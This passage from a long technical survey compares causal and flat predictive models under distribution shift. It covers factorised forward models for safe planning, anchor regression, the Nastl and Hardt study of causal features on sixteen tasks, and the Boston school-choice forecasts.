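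A factorised forward model has a small network for each variable instead. Madapathi (2026), in *Outcome-Aware Agents*, uses the form

xᵢ(t + 1) = fᵢ(variables at time t that affect xᵢ) + noise

The model also learns a table of zeros and ones that records which variables affect which. Training starts with every variable affecting every other, and a penalty on the number of links leads the model to drop unnecessary ones. An action is a hard intervention that overwrites a variable's next value, so the model skips that variable's network for one step. Other variables respond later, through their own networks.

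Suppose the water in a heating system takes an hour to reach the boiler's temperature, and each hour the room's new temperature is half its previous one plus a sixth of the water's previous one. With the boiler and the water at 60 °C, the room stays at 20 °C. If someone sets the boiler to 30 °C for an hour, the room is still at 20 °C when the water reaches 30 °C, but an hour later it is at 15 °C. A planner that must keep the room above 16 °C has to simulate two hourly steps to detect the problem.

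### When a flat model is enough

As with policies learned from pooled data, a flat forward model is enough if nothing relevant is hidden. When the planner observes the full state and no hidden variable affects both the action and what follows, recorded cases show what an action does:

P(next state | state, action) = P(next state | state, do(action))

Madapathi points out that a generic network does not need a causal model in this situation if the data cover the relevant states and actions. For the heating system, a log of people lowering the water temperature at many boiler and room temperatures would be enough.

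Training data is less likely to cover the inputs of a flat model than those of a factorised one. Twenty yes-or-no variables have about a million joint states, but if each variable depends on three others, the network that predicts it has only eight possible inputs. A factorised model can predict what follows from a state absent from its training data, as long as each network was trained on the inputs it receives in that state. A flat network may also generalise to new states, but its structure doesn't ensure that it does so correctly.

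*AnyGoal* (2026) found such failures in several kinds of learned forward models. A model trained on pushing a T-shaped block performed poorly when the task was to avoid the block, although only the combinations of states and actions were new, not the individual states or actions.

Both kinds of model can fail when a mechanism changes. If every house in the training data had the same insulation, both will be wrong about a better-insulated house, although the factorised model needs only its room network refitted.

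### Seven synthetic systems

Madapathi tested whether the factorised model leads to safer decisions. The experiment used seven randomly generated systems, five with 10 variables and two with 20, in which each variable depended on a few others at the previous step. Each system's training data covered 10,000 steps. At about half of the steps, an action set one randomly chosen variable to a random value.

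The planner then made 300 decisions per system, with six possible actions each. An action was unsafe if it pushed the safety variable past a threshold within three steps. Madapathi picked the variable with the most direct and indirect causes as the safety variable, so that a model had to trace effects through the system. The planner discarded actions that it predicted to be unsafe, chose the most promising of the rest, and did nothing if none remained. None of the six actions was safe in a quarter of the decisions.

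Madapathi compared the factorised model with three unstructured ones: a plain feed-forward network, a recurrent network and a small transformer. He ran each unstructured model both with its own way of processing actions and with an external wrapper that overwrote the correct variable. The wrapper gives every model the same correct information about what an action sets, so any remaining difference comes from how well the model has learned the system.

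The score compares each planner with an oracle, which simulates the true equations, and a "no-model" planner, which assumes that nothing will change. In one system, the oracle made unsafe choices 10% of the time, the no-model planner 32% and the factorised model 17%, so the factorised model's excess is (17 − 10)/(32 − 10), or 0.32. The table gives averages over systems, and lower is better.

| Forward model | 10 variables, action sets one | 10 variables, action sets two | 20 variables, action sets one | 20 variables, action sets two |
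|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factorised, learned graph | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Factorised, no penalty on links | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Factorised, true graph supplied | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Best unstructured model, with wrapper | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Best unstructured model, no wrapper | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Factorised, learned latent variables | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

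For single-variable actions on 10 variables, the difference between 0.25 and 0.31 is within the noise, and the factorised model was safer in only 8 of 15 paired runs. The evidence that it is safer is stronger for actions that set two variables at once, which never occurred in training. The factorised model scored 0.18 against 0.28 on these actions, and it was safer than every unstructured model in at least 13 of 15 paired runs.

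The apparently large gap between 0.41 and 0.53 on 20 variables comes from only two systems. In four of six pairs, the factorised model was safer than the unstructured model that scored 0.53. The average difference was 0.11, with a standard error of 0.12.

The models differed much more clearly in prediction than in planning. The factorised model predicted the state three steps ahead more accurately in all 396 paired comparisons, including those where its decisions were no safer. *CausalNav* (2026), which studied control under changed physical parameters, likewise found that neither the accuracy of the learned graph nor the one-step prediction error indicated how much a model helped the controller.

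Madapathi's experiments tested new actions in a system whose mechanisms stayed the same between training and testing, so they did not test a shift from outside. They do support the claim that separately learned mechanisms combine correctly in new ways, which a decision-maker also relies on after replacing one of them. The setting favoured the factorised model, because the true equations had the same form as the model and the planner knew exactly which variable each action set.

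### Which ingredient does the work

Much of the unstructured models' disadvantage came from how they handled actions. With 20 variables, the wrapper alone lowered their excess violations by 0.15 to 0.25. Anyone who knows which variables an action sets can add such a wrapper to a flat model without learning a graph.

The factorised model did almost as well without the explicit overwriting. When Madapathi instead let each variable's network learn from data how an action affects that variable, the score for single-variable actions on 10 variables rose only from 0.25 to 0.26.

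The sparse graph mattered more in the larger systems. For two-variable actions on 20 variables, the factorised model scored 0.53 without the penalty on links, about the same as the best unstructured model, and 0.40 with it. Learning which links to drop therefore accounts for nearly all of the factorised model's advantage here, although this result also comes from only two systems.

With 500 training steps, the model had not dropped any links by the end of training. It still scored 0.29 for two-variable actions on three of the 10-variable systems, compared with 0.48 for the best unstructured model without the wrapper. The wrapper reduced the feed-forward network's disadvantage from 0.19 to 0.09. So separate networks seem to help a little when data are scarce, even without a sparse graph.

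More accurate graphs would not bring the planner close to the oracle. The learned graph was exactly right in all 15 runs on 10 variables, and supplying the true graph barely changed the score. Madapathi attributes the remaining errors to noise in the training data, which makes each learned mechanism slightly wrong, and to noise in the observed state from which each simulation starts.

### The withdrawn 36-fold claim

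An earlier version of *Outcome-Aware Agents* reported that the causal model reduced safety violations 36-fold, from 18% with a transformer to 0.5%. Madapathi withdrew the claim after rerunning the experiments.

The earlier causal model had learned a graph with no links in every run. The true graph had eight links, so the two graphs differed in eight places, which Madapathi had taken as a sign of accurate recovery. The model's predictions for each variable depended only on the action.

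The model that outperformed the transformer had an empty causal graph. The task did not expose this because every action set either the safety variable or the goal variable directly, so a model could succeed by knowing that setting a variable to 2 makes it 2, without knowing how any variable affects another. The transformer failed because the unsafe values lay between 1.6 and 2.5, whereas actions in the training data never went beyond 1.5. When Madapathi moved the thresholds so that all values fell inside the training range, the transformer's violation rate dropped from 15.6% to 2.0%. The original comparison had therefore measured how well the models extrapolated to larger numbers.

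### The choice of variables

In the last row of the table, the same causal architecture does worse than all the unstructured models. In that version, an encoder first turned the observations into latent variables, and the model learned its graph over those. An action on the third observed variable overwrote the third latent variable, but nothing in training made the two correspond.

Suppose the true variables are x and y, both equal to 1, and the encoder has learned their sum, x + y = 2, and their difference, x − y = 0. Together these contain all the information in x and y. An action that sets x to 0 should leave y at 1, so the sum should become 1 and the difference −1. If the model instead sets the sum to 0 and leaves the difference at 0, it will predict that both x and y are 0, even though the action should change only x.

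When Madapathi applied the wrapper to the observed variables instead, the latent model's excess on 10 variables fell from 0.68 to 0.34. A latent model without the penalty on links and with extra training data scored 0.20, the best result for single-variable actions on 10 variables. The extra data, which a simulator can supply but a hospital can't, showed what would have happened at each step under a different action with exactly the same noise.

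Liu, Huang and Shi (2026) prove in *I Act Therefore I Am* that a model can recover the true variables from images, up to their order and a rescaling of each one, if the images determine the state and different actions change the mechanisms in sufficiently varied ways. For d variables, sufficient variation requires 2d + 1 suitable actions. In their simulations, the average correlation between learned and true variables rose from 0.86 with five distinct actions to 0.96 with fifty.

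The experiments also show that a causal model needs more than a representation that keeps the information about the true state. In a task where a robot moves a cube, a decoder could recover the true state almost perfectly from one unstructured model's representation, with 99% of the variance explained. But the average correlation between that model's individual variables and the true ones was only 0.49. A flat predictor can use variables that are mixed together in this way, but a causal model that overwrites one variable at a time cannot.

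If the true variables are available during training, researchers can tie the latent variables to them. Ding, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models*, inserted a causal layer into eight existing forward models and trained it partly to match the simulator's true state. They then altered one variable and tested whether each model could pick the resulting next state from a set of candidates. On a simulation of three bodies attracting one another, the causal layer improved accuracy for seven of the eight models, in one case from 11% to 41%. In the other three domains, it improved accuracy in 14 of 24 cases and reduced it in the other 10.

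In a separate test on the three-body problem, Ding and colleagues removed the term that tied the latent variables to the true state. Accuracy at picking the next state when nothing had been altered fell from 91% to 9%. They did not test whether any of these models led to better plans.

### A null result under changed layouts

In *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, Ghosh (2026) changed the environment itself. In one of the three tasks, two agents have to open a red door and then a blue one. In another, two agents meet in a corridor too narrow for them to pass each other, so one has to pull aside. Ghosh learned a causal graph from recordings of expert behaviour mixed with varying amounts of random action. Some models used a mask based on the graph to reduce the weight of inputs that seemed causally irrelevant, while a comparison model had no graph.

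Across 1,240 trained models, those with more accurate graphs also made better predictions when the agents behaved in unfamiliar ways. The correlation between graph error and prediction error was 0.59. But it was 0.69 for the comparison model, which was not given the graph. The share of random actions in the training data affected both errors, because more random actions made the graph easier to learn and also exposed the models to more situations. When Ghosh held that share fixed, the correlation disappeared.

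Ghosh then froze the models and tested them on seven changed layouts, including some with stretched, mirrored or rotated rooms. Overall, the masked model did no better than the model without a graph.

Ghosh attributes the null result in the two-door task to how little the mask removed. It left 21 or 22 of the 29 inputs open, because it had to admit or block each input for all predictions at once. Even if an agent's position affects only its own next position, and a door's state affects only that door, a shared mask has to admit both. A model with a separate network for each variable could use each input only for the predictions it affects. The null result is therefore evidence against masking the inputs of a flat network, but weaker evidence about factorised models like Madapathi's.

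The mask helped in some cases. When the room was stretched and the agents saw only part of it, the masked model had 0.53 times the error of the graph-free model in the area the training data covered. When the agents saw everything, the mask made predictions worse, as one would expect if a flat model already has all the inputs it needs.

The mask helped most when Ghosh swapped the states of the two doors, opening the one that should have been closed. No model predicted the doors correctly, but the masked model's error for the agents' own movements was 0.03, compared with 2.37 without a graph. The mask kept misleading door readings out of the movement prediction, which didn't need them, much as the X₂ rule in the bandit avoided damage by ignoring X₁.

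A wrong mask can make a model perform worse than having no mask. When Ghosh corrupted the masks at random, the models did worse than unmasked ones in all six combinations of task and observation. Someone unsure of a learned graph may therefore be better off with a flat model.

Training on more random actions reduced errors for unfamiliar behaviour within the original room by up to a factor of 100, but did not have the same effect when the room itself changed. On rearranged layouts, the median error rose from 1.9 times the error in the original room with the fewest random actions to 5.3 times with the most. These ratios somewhat exaggerate the problem, because in the two-door task the error in the original room was about 20 times lower after training with mostly random actions. Still, even with thorough exploration of one room in the training data, the models did not learn to predict positions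 outside it.

### Changing the background, the objects or the robot

*CausalDreamer* (2026) tests planning after outside changes to the scene. It compares a pretrained model with a factored model, which separates its representation into factors. Random actions score about 0. Over six changed tasks, the factored model averaged 0.307 and the pretrained model 0.246. The advantage came from the tasks with a distracting background or a different object. For example, when the task was to turn an object with a finger against a distracting background, the factored model scored 0.316 and the pretrained model 0.087. The factored model did worse on all three tasks with a changed maze, and neither model planned meaningfully better than random in entirely new environments.

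A background is an unstable input that a model can safely ignore. A maze's layout, however, determines which moves are possible, so a planner that ignored a change in it would choose bad routes.

However, structure may not be the main reason models are robust to changes in appearance. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026) compares three models on planning tasks. One represents each object separately, one uses features of image patches, and one learns its whole representation from scratch. When the objects' appearance changed, the object-based model kept the highest success rate, the patch-based model's fell moderately, and the third model's collapsed. The two robust models shared the same pretrained image features, which seem to explain most of their advantage. Without the patch-based model, the results would have suggested that the advantage came from representing objects separately.

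To study the effect of a change of robot, Liu and colleagues trained models on videos of three types of robot and tested them on two others, the Franka and the Sawyer, without further training. Their model predicts each latent variable with its own network, from the action and the variables up to it in a fixed order. The unstructured models used the same encoder design. The table gives R² for predictions 20 steps ahead, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

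| Model | Franka | Sawyer |
|---|---|---|
| One network per latent variable | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| LeWM (unstructured) | 0.01 | 0.52 |
| PLDM (unstructured) | −8.73 | −13.32 |

These differences are large, but each model predicted its own latent variables, and some representations are easier to predict than others. If 95% of the variation in a representation came from backgrounds that differ between videos and stay fixed within each one, predicting that nothing will move would give an R² of 0.90, even if later movements were unrelated to earlier ones. Liu and colleagues also gave their model a different training objective, so the separate networks may not explain the result. They did not use the predictions to control a robot, which Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, treats as a separate test from prediction.

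Even the robust planners failed when the physics of the task changed. In *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, every model failed when the objects changed shape, because a new shape alters how an object moves when pushed. Representing each object separately did not give the planner the new contact mechanism. The planner would have needed new data to relearn it, though a factorised model might need less. Ghosh and Liu and colleagues tested frozen models, so their experiments do not show whether it would.

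## How strong the shift must be, and tests on real data

A causal model usually performs worse than a flat model in environments that resemble the training data, so it is the better choice only when the shift is large enough. In the bandit, for example, the flat rule performed better until g fell to 0.25. The last premise of the argument is that the flat model's loss under the shift exceeds this disadvantage of the causal model. Linear regression makes the trade-off easy to calculate, but only real data can show how often shifts are large enough to favor the causal model.

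### Unlimited shifts and mild ones

Suppose stress H makes people eat more salt and also raises their blood pressure directly, but nobody records it. Let A be how salty the local food is compared with the average, X a person's salt intake and Y their blood pressure, all in suitable units:

X = A + H

Y = X + H

In training, A and H are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. An extra unit of salt raises blood pressure by 1, so the causal coefficient is 1. Someone who predicts Y as bX makes the error

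Y − bX = (1 − b)A + (2 − b)H

Least squares minimises (1 − b)² + (2 − b)², which gives b = 1.5 and a mean squared error of 0.5. The causal coefficient has an error of 1, twice as large, because it does not account for high salt intake also being a sign of stress.

Now suppose a hospital puts everyone on a diet with salt content x. Salt intake is then unrelated to stress, and the mean squared error becomes (1 − b)²x² + 1. The error is 1 for any diet if b = 1, but for any other b it grows without limit as x moves away from 0. At x = 10, the least-squares weight has an error of 26. The causal coefficient therefore has the smallest worst-case error over all interventions on the input. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2019) states this result for linear causal models in general. The result covers only interventions on the inputs, so it does not apply if the shift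 changes the outcome's mechanism or a cause that the model leaves out.

Few outside shifts are as drastic as the hospital diet. If people move to a region with saltier food, A changes, but stressed people still eat more salt than their neighbours. Let s² be the average of A² in the new environment; in training, this average was 1. The least-squares weight has an error of 0.25 + 0.25s², while the causal coefficient has an error of 1. The two errors are equal at s² = 3, so the causal coefficient is better only if local food typically differs from the old average by more than about 1.7 times the typical difference in training.

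### Anchor regression

Rothenhäusler and colleagues propose a compromise for people who expect moderate shifts. Their method needs an *anchor*, a recorded variable such as A that comes from outside the system and makes the training data vary. It can also be a label for the hospital or the year. Anchor regression chooses b to minimise

E[(part of the error that A does not predict)²] + γ E[(part of the error that A predicts)²]

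If the anchor is a hospital label, the second part is each hospital's average error, so a large γ penalises predictions that are too high on average in one hospital and too low in another. One can fit the model by multiplying the hospital averages of X and Y by √γ, leaving the differences within hospitals unchanged, and running an ordinary regression.

In the salt example the quantity to minimise is (2 − b)² + γ(1 − b)², and the solution is

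b = (2 + γ)/(1 + γ)

At γ = 0, b is 2, the slope after removing the influence of A from both X and Y. At γ = 1, it is 1.5, the least-squares weight. As γ grows, b approaches 1, which economists call the instrumental-variable solution. That solution uses only the differences in salt intake that local food causes, and stress does not affect those differences.

The parameter γ also corresponds to the size of a shift. The error in a new environment is (2 − b)² + s²(1 − b)², the same expression with s² in place of γ. The b that minimises the expression for γ = 4 therefore minimises the worst-case error over all environments with s² up to 4, where local food differs from the average by up to twice as much as in training.

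| Average of A² in the new environment | Least squares (b = 1.5) | Anchor regression with γ = 4 (b = 1.2) | Causal coefficient (b = 1) | Best weight for that environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 (training) | 0.50 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 25 | 6.50 | 1.64 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

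The causal coefficient is never the best choice for a shift in A of known size, although it comes close for large shifts. Its advantage is that it can be used without knowing the size. For example, if the new environment will have either s² = 1 or s² = 25, the causal coefficient has a lower expected error than least squares once the chance of the large shift exceeds about 8%. If the large shift is only s² = 9, that chance has to exceed 25%.

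Rothenhäusler and colleagues extend the guarantee to several variables and anchors. The extended guarantee covers shifts that push the variables in the same directions as the anchors did in training, up to a size set by γ. Under shifts in other directions, anchor regression can have a larger error than least squares. Suppose local food stays the same but an economic crisis makes everyone more stressed, so that the average of H² rises from 1 to 5. The error is then 1.5 for least squares, 3.24 for anchor regression with γ = 4 and 5 for the causal coefficient. The causal coefficient has the largest error because it ignores the information that salt intake carries about stress, which matters most when stress is what has changed.

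Anchors can also affect the outcome directly. If salty regions have other habits that raise blood pressure by A/2, the error becomes (1.5 − b)A + (2 − b)H. For very large γ, anchor regression now gives b = 1.5, so changes in A don't affect its error. The effect of salt is still 1, however, so a prediction rule can be robust to a whole family of shifts without being causal.

*Beyond Invariance* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea of partial reliance to neural networks. It splits a network's representation of speech, video and text into factors. The network drops factors that barely affect its predictions, keeps those with a stable effect even if their distribution shifts, and reduces the weight of those with an unstable effect. The network's accuracy under shift on two data sets was 81.2% and 78.5%, compared with 79.7% and 76.8% for the best rival system.

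### Sixteen prediction tasks

*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) is the largest direct test of causal features on real data. It uses 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with a natural division into training and test environments. In one task, a model that predicts hospital deaths is trained on patients with insurance other than Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, and then tested on Medicare patients.

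Nastl and Hardt sorted the features of each task by hand, using published research and advice from a medical practitioner:

- A *causal* feature almost certainly affects the target, and it is hard to argue that the target affects the feature.
- An *arguably causal* feature either belongs to the first group, or plausibly affects the target but might also be affected by it.
- An *anti-causal* feature is almost certainly an effect of the target.

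To predict diabetes, the researchers labelled sex, education, marital status and former smoking as causal. They labelled obesity and diet as only arguably causal, because people with diabetes have reasons to change how they eat and may gain weight from insulin. They labelled high blood pressure and heart disease as anti-causal.

Nastl and Hardt then trained models on each set of features. The learners included tree ensembles, neural networks, methods designed to be robust to shifts and, in the eight tasks with enough training environments, causal methods such as invariant risk minimisation. They tried 50 settings for each learner and chose among them using only data from the training environments. The main results come from about 42,000 trained models.

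They compared accuracy in the training environments, accuracy in the test environment, and the difference between the two, which they call the *shift gap*. In all 16 tasks, models that used all the features had the highest accuracy in both kinds of environment, within statistical error. Models that used the arguably causal features came next, and those that used only the causal features came last.

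The table describes three of the tasks. The last column is approximate and covers both the feature sets and a rule that always predicts the most common label.

| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal | Test environment | Accuracy there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income of at least $56,000 | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 | New England | 60% to 80% |
| Unemployment | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 | People without a high-school diploma | 95% to 96% |
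| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 | Racial groups not in training | 82.5% to 83.5% |

For income, the choice of features made a large difference. The four causal features were age, sex, race and place of birth, so a model limited to them cannot use a person's occupation or working hours. For unemployment and diabetes, the accuracies all fell within about one percentage point, because most people are employed and most do not have diabetes. Accuracy is a weak measure when one label is so common, but Nastl and Hardt found the same pattern when they gave both labels equal weight.

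Models with causal features rarely gained stability in return for their lower accuracy. In seven of the 16 tasks, they lost significantly more accuracy in the new environment than models with all features. They lost less in only one task, predicting hospital deaths, where the causal model predicted that everyone would survive. In seven tasks the causal models did little more than predict the most common label.

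Adding anti-causal features to the causal or arguably causal ones improved accuracy in the new environment in all five tasks that had them, even though these features should be the riskiest, since an outside shift can easily change how an effect arises. For example, age and disability status help a little in predicting whether someone is unemployed, and the number of weeks they worked last year helps a lot, even though it is a consequence of unemployment. On their own, the anti-causal features were useless in the training environments in all five tasks, and in two they did very badly in the new environment.

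The causal learning methods never outperformed ordinary learners that used the arguably causal features, which were sorted by hand. Invariant causal prediction identified at least one cause in only one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt applied it. They also repeated the comparison after removing features from the causal set one at a time, and tried 500 random subsets of features per task. The only clear exceptions to the original result were in a task about whether pupils answer a question correctly. Models for that task did better in new schools without the feature that recorded which skill a question tested, but that feature is almost certainly a cause.

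### Why the causal features lost

These results do not contradict the worst-case theorem, because its assumptions may fail in all 16 tasks. For example, the data may have lacked important causes. Nastl and Hardt describe their labels as approximations, limited to what the surveys and hospitals had recorded. Testing whether one recorded feature was mislabelled does not rule out unrecorded causes.

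A missing cause can greatly increase the error. In the earlier example from Kostin and colleagues, with two causes and two effects, a regression on both causes has an error of 1 however large the shift t is. If only one cause is available, the error is 2 + t², which is larger than the flat regression's 1/3 + t²/9 for every t, and the gap grows with the shift. Invariant causal prediction can lead to this mistake. If only the first cause varied between the training environments, the procedure would correctly identify that cause but leave out the other.

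Another explanation is that the shifts were mild. Nastl and Hardt ran simulations in which a target had a cause, an effect and a spuriously related feature, along with hidden common causes. They trained on 1,000 cases and then shifted one part of the system by 0 to 10 standard deviations of the noise. Using all features gave the best accuracy in the new environment unless the shift affected only the target's effect, and even then the causal feature did best only when the shift was strong.

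These simulations favoured the flat model in one respect, because a large shift in a cause is not a severe test of classification accuracy. The task was to predict whether the target exceeded 0. If a cause has a weight of 0.5, shifting it by 10 moves the target by 5. Nearly every case then falls on the same side of 0, so the task is easy for any model whose predictions follow the shift.

The real shifts did include large changes in how often the outcome occurred. Poverty rates differed so much between US citizens and non-citizens that a rule that always predicted the same household poverty status lost 21.6 percentage points of accuracy from one group to the other. In a task about college completion, the same kind of rule lost 18.4 points. But such changes can happen without reversing the relation between any feature and the outcome, and an unstable feature is harmful only when that relation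 reverses or comes close to reversing.

Nastl and Hardt suggest a related explanation for why using all features did best. If environments differ only in how common each kind of person is, the best classifier is the same in all of them, as long as the features describe people fully enough. Good learners trained on large tables may come close to that classifier. Saengkyongam and colleagues proved that pooling the data is optimal under these conditions.

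The mechanism that produces the outcome may also have changed. Nastl and Hardt point out that social scientists rarely expect causal effects to be universal. Smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee, but much less in California. If the effect of a cause differs between environments, a model that uses only causes is not guaranteed to be robust. Adding effects of the outcome as features may then help, because they reflect the outcome that actually occurred. For example, if a new law makes disabled people more likely to find work, a model that relies on disability status will overestimate their unemployment, but including their recorded working weeks will partly correct the error.

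The remedy depends on the explanation. If causes are missing from the data, better data would help. If the shifts are mild, a compromise such as anchor regression is suitable. If the outcome's mechanism has changed, only information from the new environment can help. Nobody can tell which explanation applies to the 16 tasks, because the true causal graph is unknown for all of them.

### Whether the benchmarks contain harmful shifts

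Some researchers object that such comparisons could hardly have come out differently. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) examine *accuracy on the line*, a pattern in which models that are more accurate in the training environments are usually also more accurate in new ones. If unstable correlations did serious harm, some models should gain accuracy in the training environments by relying on them and then lose it in new ones. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that the pattern arises because many benchmarks do not include shifts that make unstable correlations harmful, although they are meant to test for that harm.

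In the bandit, for example, a benchmark that trained policies at g = 1 and tested them at g = 0.5 would rank the flat rule above the X₂ rule, even though X₁ is unstable. The ranking would reverse only if the test value of g were below the break-even value.

Averages can also hide harm that is present in the test data. Suppose a new model raises accuracy from 80% to 90% for nine tenths of the patients in a new hospital but lowers it from 70% to 40% for the rest. Overall accuracy still rises, from 79% to 85%. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method that searches test sets for such groups, and found coherent subsets of widely used benchmarks in which accuracy on the line did not hold. Because the method searches for these subsets, the finding shows that failures exist within apparently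 good results, but not how often to expect them.

Studies that create a harmful shift confirm that it must be severe before specialised methods, designed for new environments, clearly outperform ordinary training. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial correlations to clinical data and reversed them in the test environment. The specialised methods did significantly better only when the correlation was extreme. Ordinary training then relied on it completely and did worse than chance after the reversal. Even then, the specialised methods performed poorly compared with a model trained on data without the artificial correlation. The warfarin study likewise found a clear advantage for invariance only after the researchers added an unstable feature.

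Planted correlations can show whether a method works when a relation reverses, but not how common reversals are. Natural data are better evidence of that, and the results on the 16 tasks favour flat regression, at least for tables of personal data with broad features such as age and occupation. Nastl and Hardt conclude that advocates of causal methods should now provide real benchmarks on which these methods succeed. That seems fair for prediction, but someone who must avoid a rare disaster cannot rely on its absence from 16 data sets.

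### Choosing a model with a few local outcomes

An analyst who has a few outcomes from the new environment doesn't have to choose between the flat and the causal model in advance. Kostin and colleagues study how many outcomes are needed. They train one regression on each candidate set of features in the old environments, then use the new outcomes to discard candidates that predict badly. Their method also compares the candidates with a regression on the new data alone, so that using the old data cannot make predictions much worse.

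The number of outcomes needed depends on the *margin*, the difference in error between the good candidates and the bad ones. In the example with two causes and two effects, the margin between the flat regression and the best stable set, which leaves out the shifted effect, is 5/6 at t = 3. At t = 1.5 it is 1/12, so it takes about ten times as many outcomes to tell which model is better. Kostin and colleagues prove that with too few outcomes for a given margin, no algorithm can reliably avoid a loss of about the size of the margin. But when the margin is small, the wrong choice adds little error, only 0.08 at t = 1.5.

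In their simulations of this example, the method used four or eight outcomes from the new environment. They compared three levels of prior knowledge: the full graph and the list of shifted variables, the sets that had been stable in earlier environments, and no causal knowledge. For small shifts, all three versions chose the flat regression. For large shifts, all three chose the best stable set, because four outcomes were enough to identify the bad candidates even without causal knowledge. Prior knowledge helped most for medium shifts, where the version with four outcomes and no causal knowledge made the largest errors.

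Causal knowledge is therefore most useful before any outcomes arrive, or when a shift is large enough to matter but too small to detect quickly. The guarantee requires a minimum number of outcomes, which grows with the number of features, and applies only to linear regression.

Kostin and colleagues also tried the method on gene activity data, predicting one gene's activity from that of the others. No set of genes passed the test for stability across the training environments, probably because many hidden variables affected all the genes. The researchers had to start from all 512 possible sets, so the causal part of the method contributed nothing in this experiment.

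### What accuracy leaves out about decisions

The models in the 16 tasks predict outcomes such as who is unemployed or who has diabetes, but no task includes an action based on those predictions. The study is therefore strong evidence about prediction but much weaker evidence about policies.

In the salt example, suppose a doctor is considering a diet that cuts a patient's salt intake by one unit and is worth the inconvenience only if blood pressure falls by at least 1.2. The least-squares weight implies a fall of 1.5, so the doctor prescribes the diet. The actual fall is 1, because the diet does not reduce the patient's stress. The causal coefficient leads to the right decision, not to prescribe it, even though its prediction error in training is twice as large. Least squares works better if the doctor only wants to know whose blood pressure to check.

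The causal model has the advantage here even without a change of environment, because the action itself breaks the link between salt and stress. If doctors assigned the action at random and the training data record it, flat regression also estimates its effect correctly. Comparing the two models for policy then requires testing whether that effect, or at least the best action, stays the same after the shift, which a test of predictive accuracy cannot establish.

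Nastl and Hardt themselves say that causal methods may be useful for predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital. Suppose 20% of a high-risk group would die at home, but intensive care in hospital reduces this to 5%, while 10% of other patients die wherever they are. A model trained on hospital records will predict a lower risk of death for the high-risk group than for other patients. It will be accurate in any new hospital that provides the same care, so testing it across such hospitals would not reveal a problem. But if doctors use the model to decide whom to send home, they will send the high-risk patients, who most need hospital care.

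The loss of accuracy from dropping a feature can also overstate the harm to decisions, since a policy only has to rank the actions correctly. A proper test would therefore compare the regret of policies across real environments. The trial of walking suggestions was an attempt at this with simulated responses. Measuring regret requires knowing what would have happened under other actions, which ordinary records do not contain.

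### Forecasts for Boston's schools

A school reform in Boston let researchers compare causal forecasts with what people later did. In 2013 the city was considering several plans that would change which schools each family could apply to. At the request of the mayor and the school district, Parag Pathak and Peng Shi forecast the plans' effects, and their work contributed to the choice of a plan that changed the options of thousands of applicants. They updated the forecasts before the plan took effect, and their paper *How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work?* (2021) compares them with the actual outcomes.

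Pathak and Shi made their main forecasts with structural models, which estimate how much families value features of a school such as its distance from home. If these preferences stay the same, one can replace the old list of available schools with the new one and recompute each family's choices, just as one would replace one mechanism in a factorised model. Pathak and Shi compared the structural models with a simple ad hoc model of families' choices. The forecasts included access to schools, travel, and the number of children left without a place.

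In one of the two grades Pathak and Shi examined, the simple model did as well as the structural ones. Most of the structural models' inconsistency came from errors in forecasting who would apply. When Pathak and Shi used the actual applicants' characteristics instead, the structural models predicted both families' choices and the outcomes that mattered to the district better than the simple model did.

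An invented example shows how a good model of choices can do worse than a crude one. Suppose a school district expects 600 applicants from the north of the city and 400 from the south, but gets the reverse. In reality, 32% of northern and 9% of southern families choose a certain school.

| Forecast | Expected applicants | Actual applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Structural model (30% of northern and 10% of southern families) | 220 | 180 |
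| Simple model (20% of all families) | 200 | 200 |
| Number who chose the school | – | 182 |

The structural model describes choices almost perfectly, but its original forecast, which relied on a wrong prediction of who would apply, is off by 38, compared with 18 for the simple model. With the actual applicants, its error falls to 2. The simple model ignores where families live, so the wrong prediction did not affect it, but it also cannot improve when given the actual applicants.

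The Boston results give some support to the idea that a mechanism can stay usable after a large change in its inputs. The models of families' preferences carried over to new lists of schools well enough to beat the simple alternative. But the district had to choose a plan before anyone knew who would apply, so the more favourable comparison was not available at the time. Keeping the mechanisms separate let Pathak and Shi find out afterwards which part of the forecast had failed, but it did not supply the missing information about the new applicants. A forecast that combines several mechanisms needs all of them to be accurate enough.
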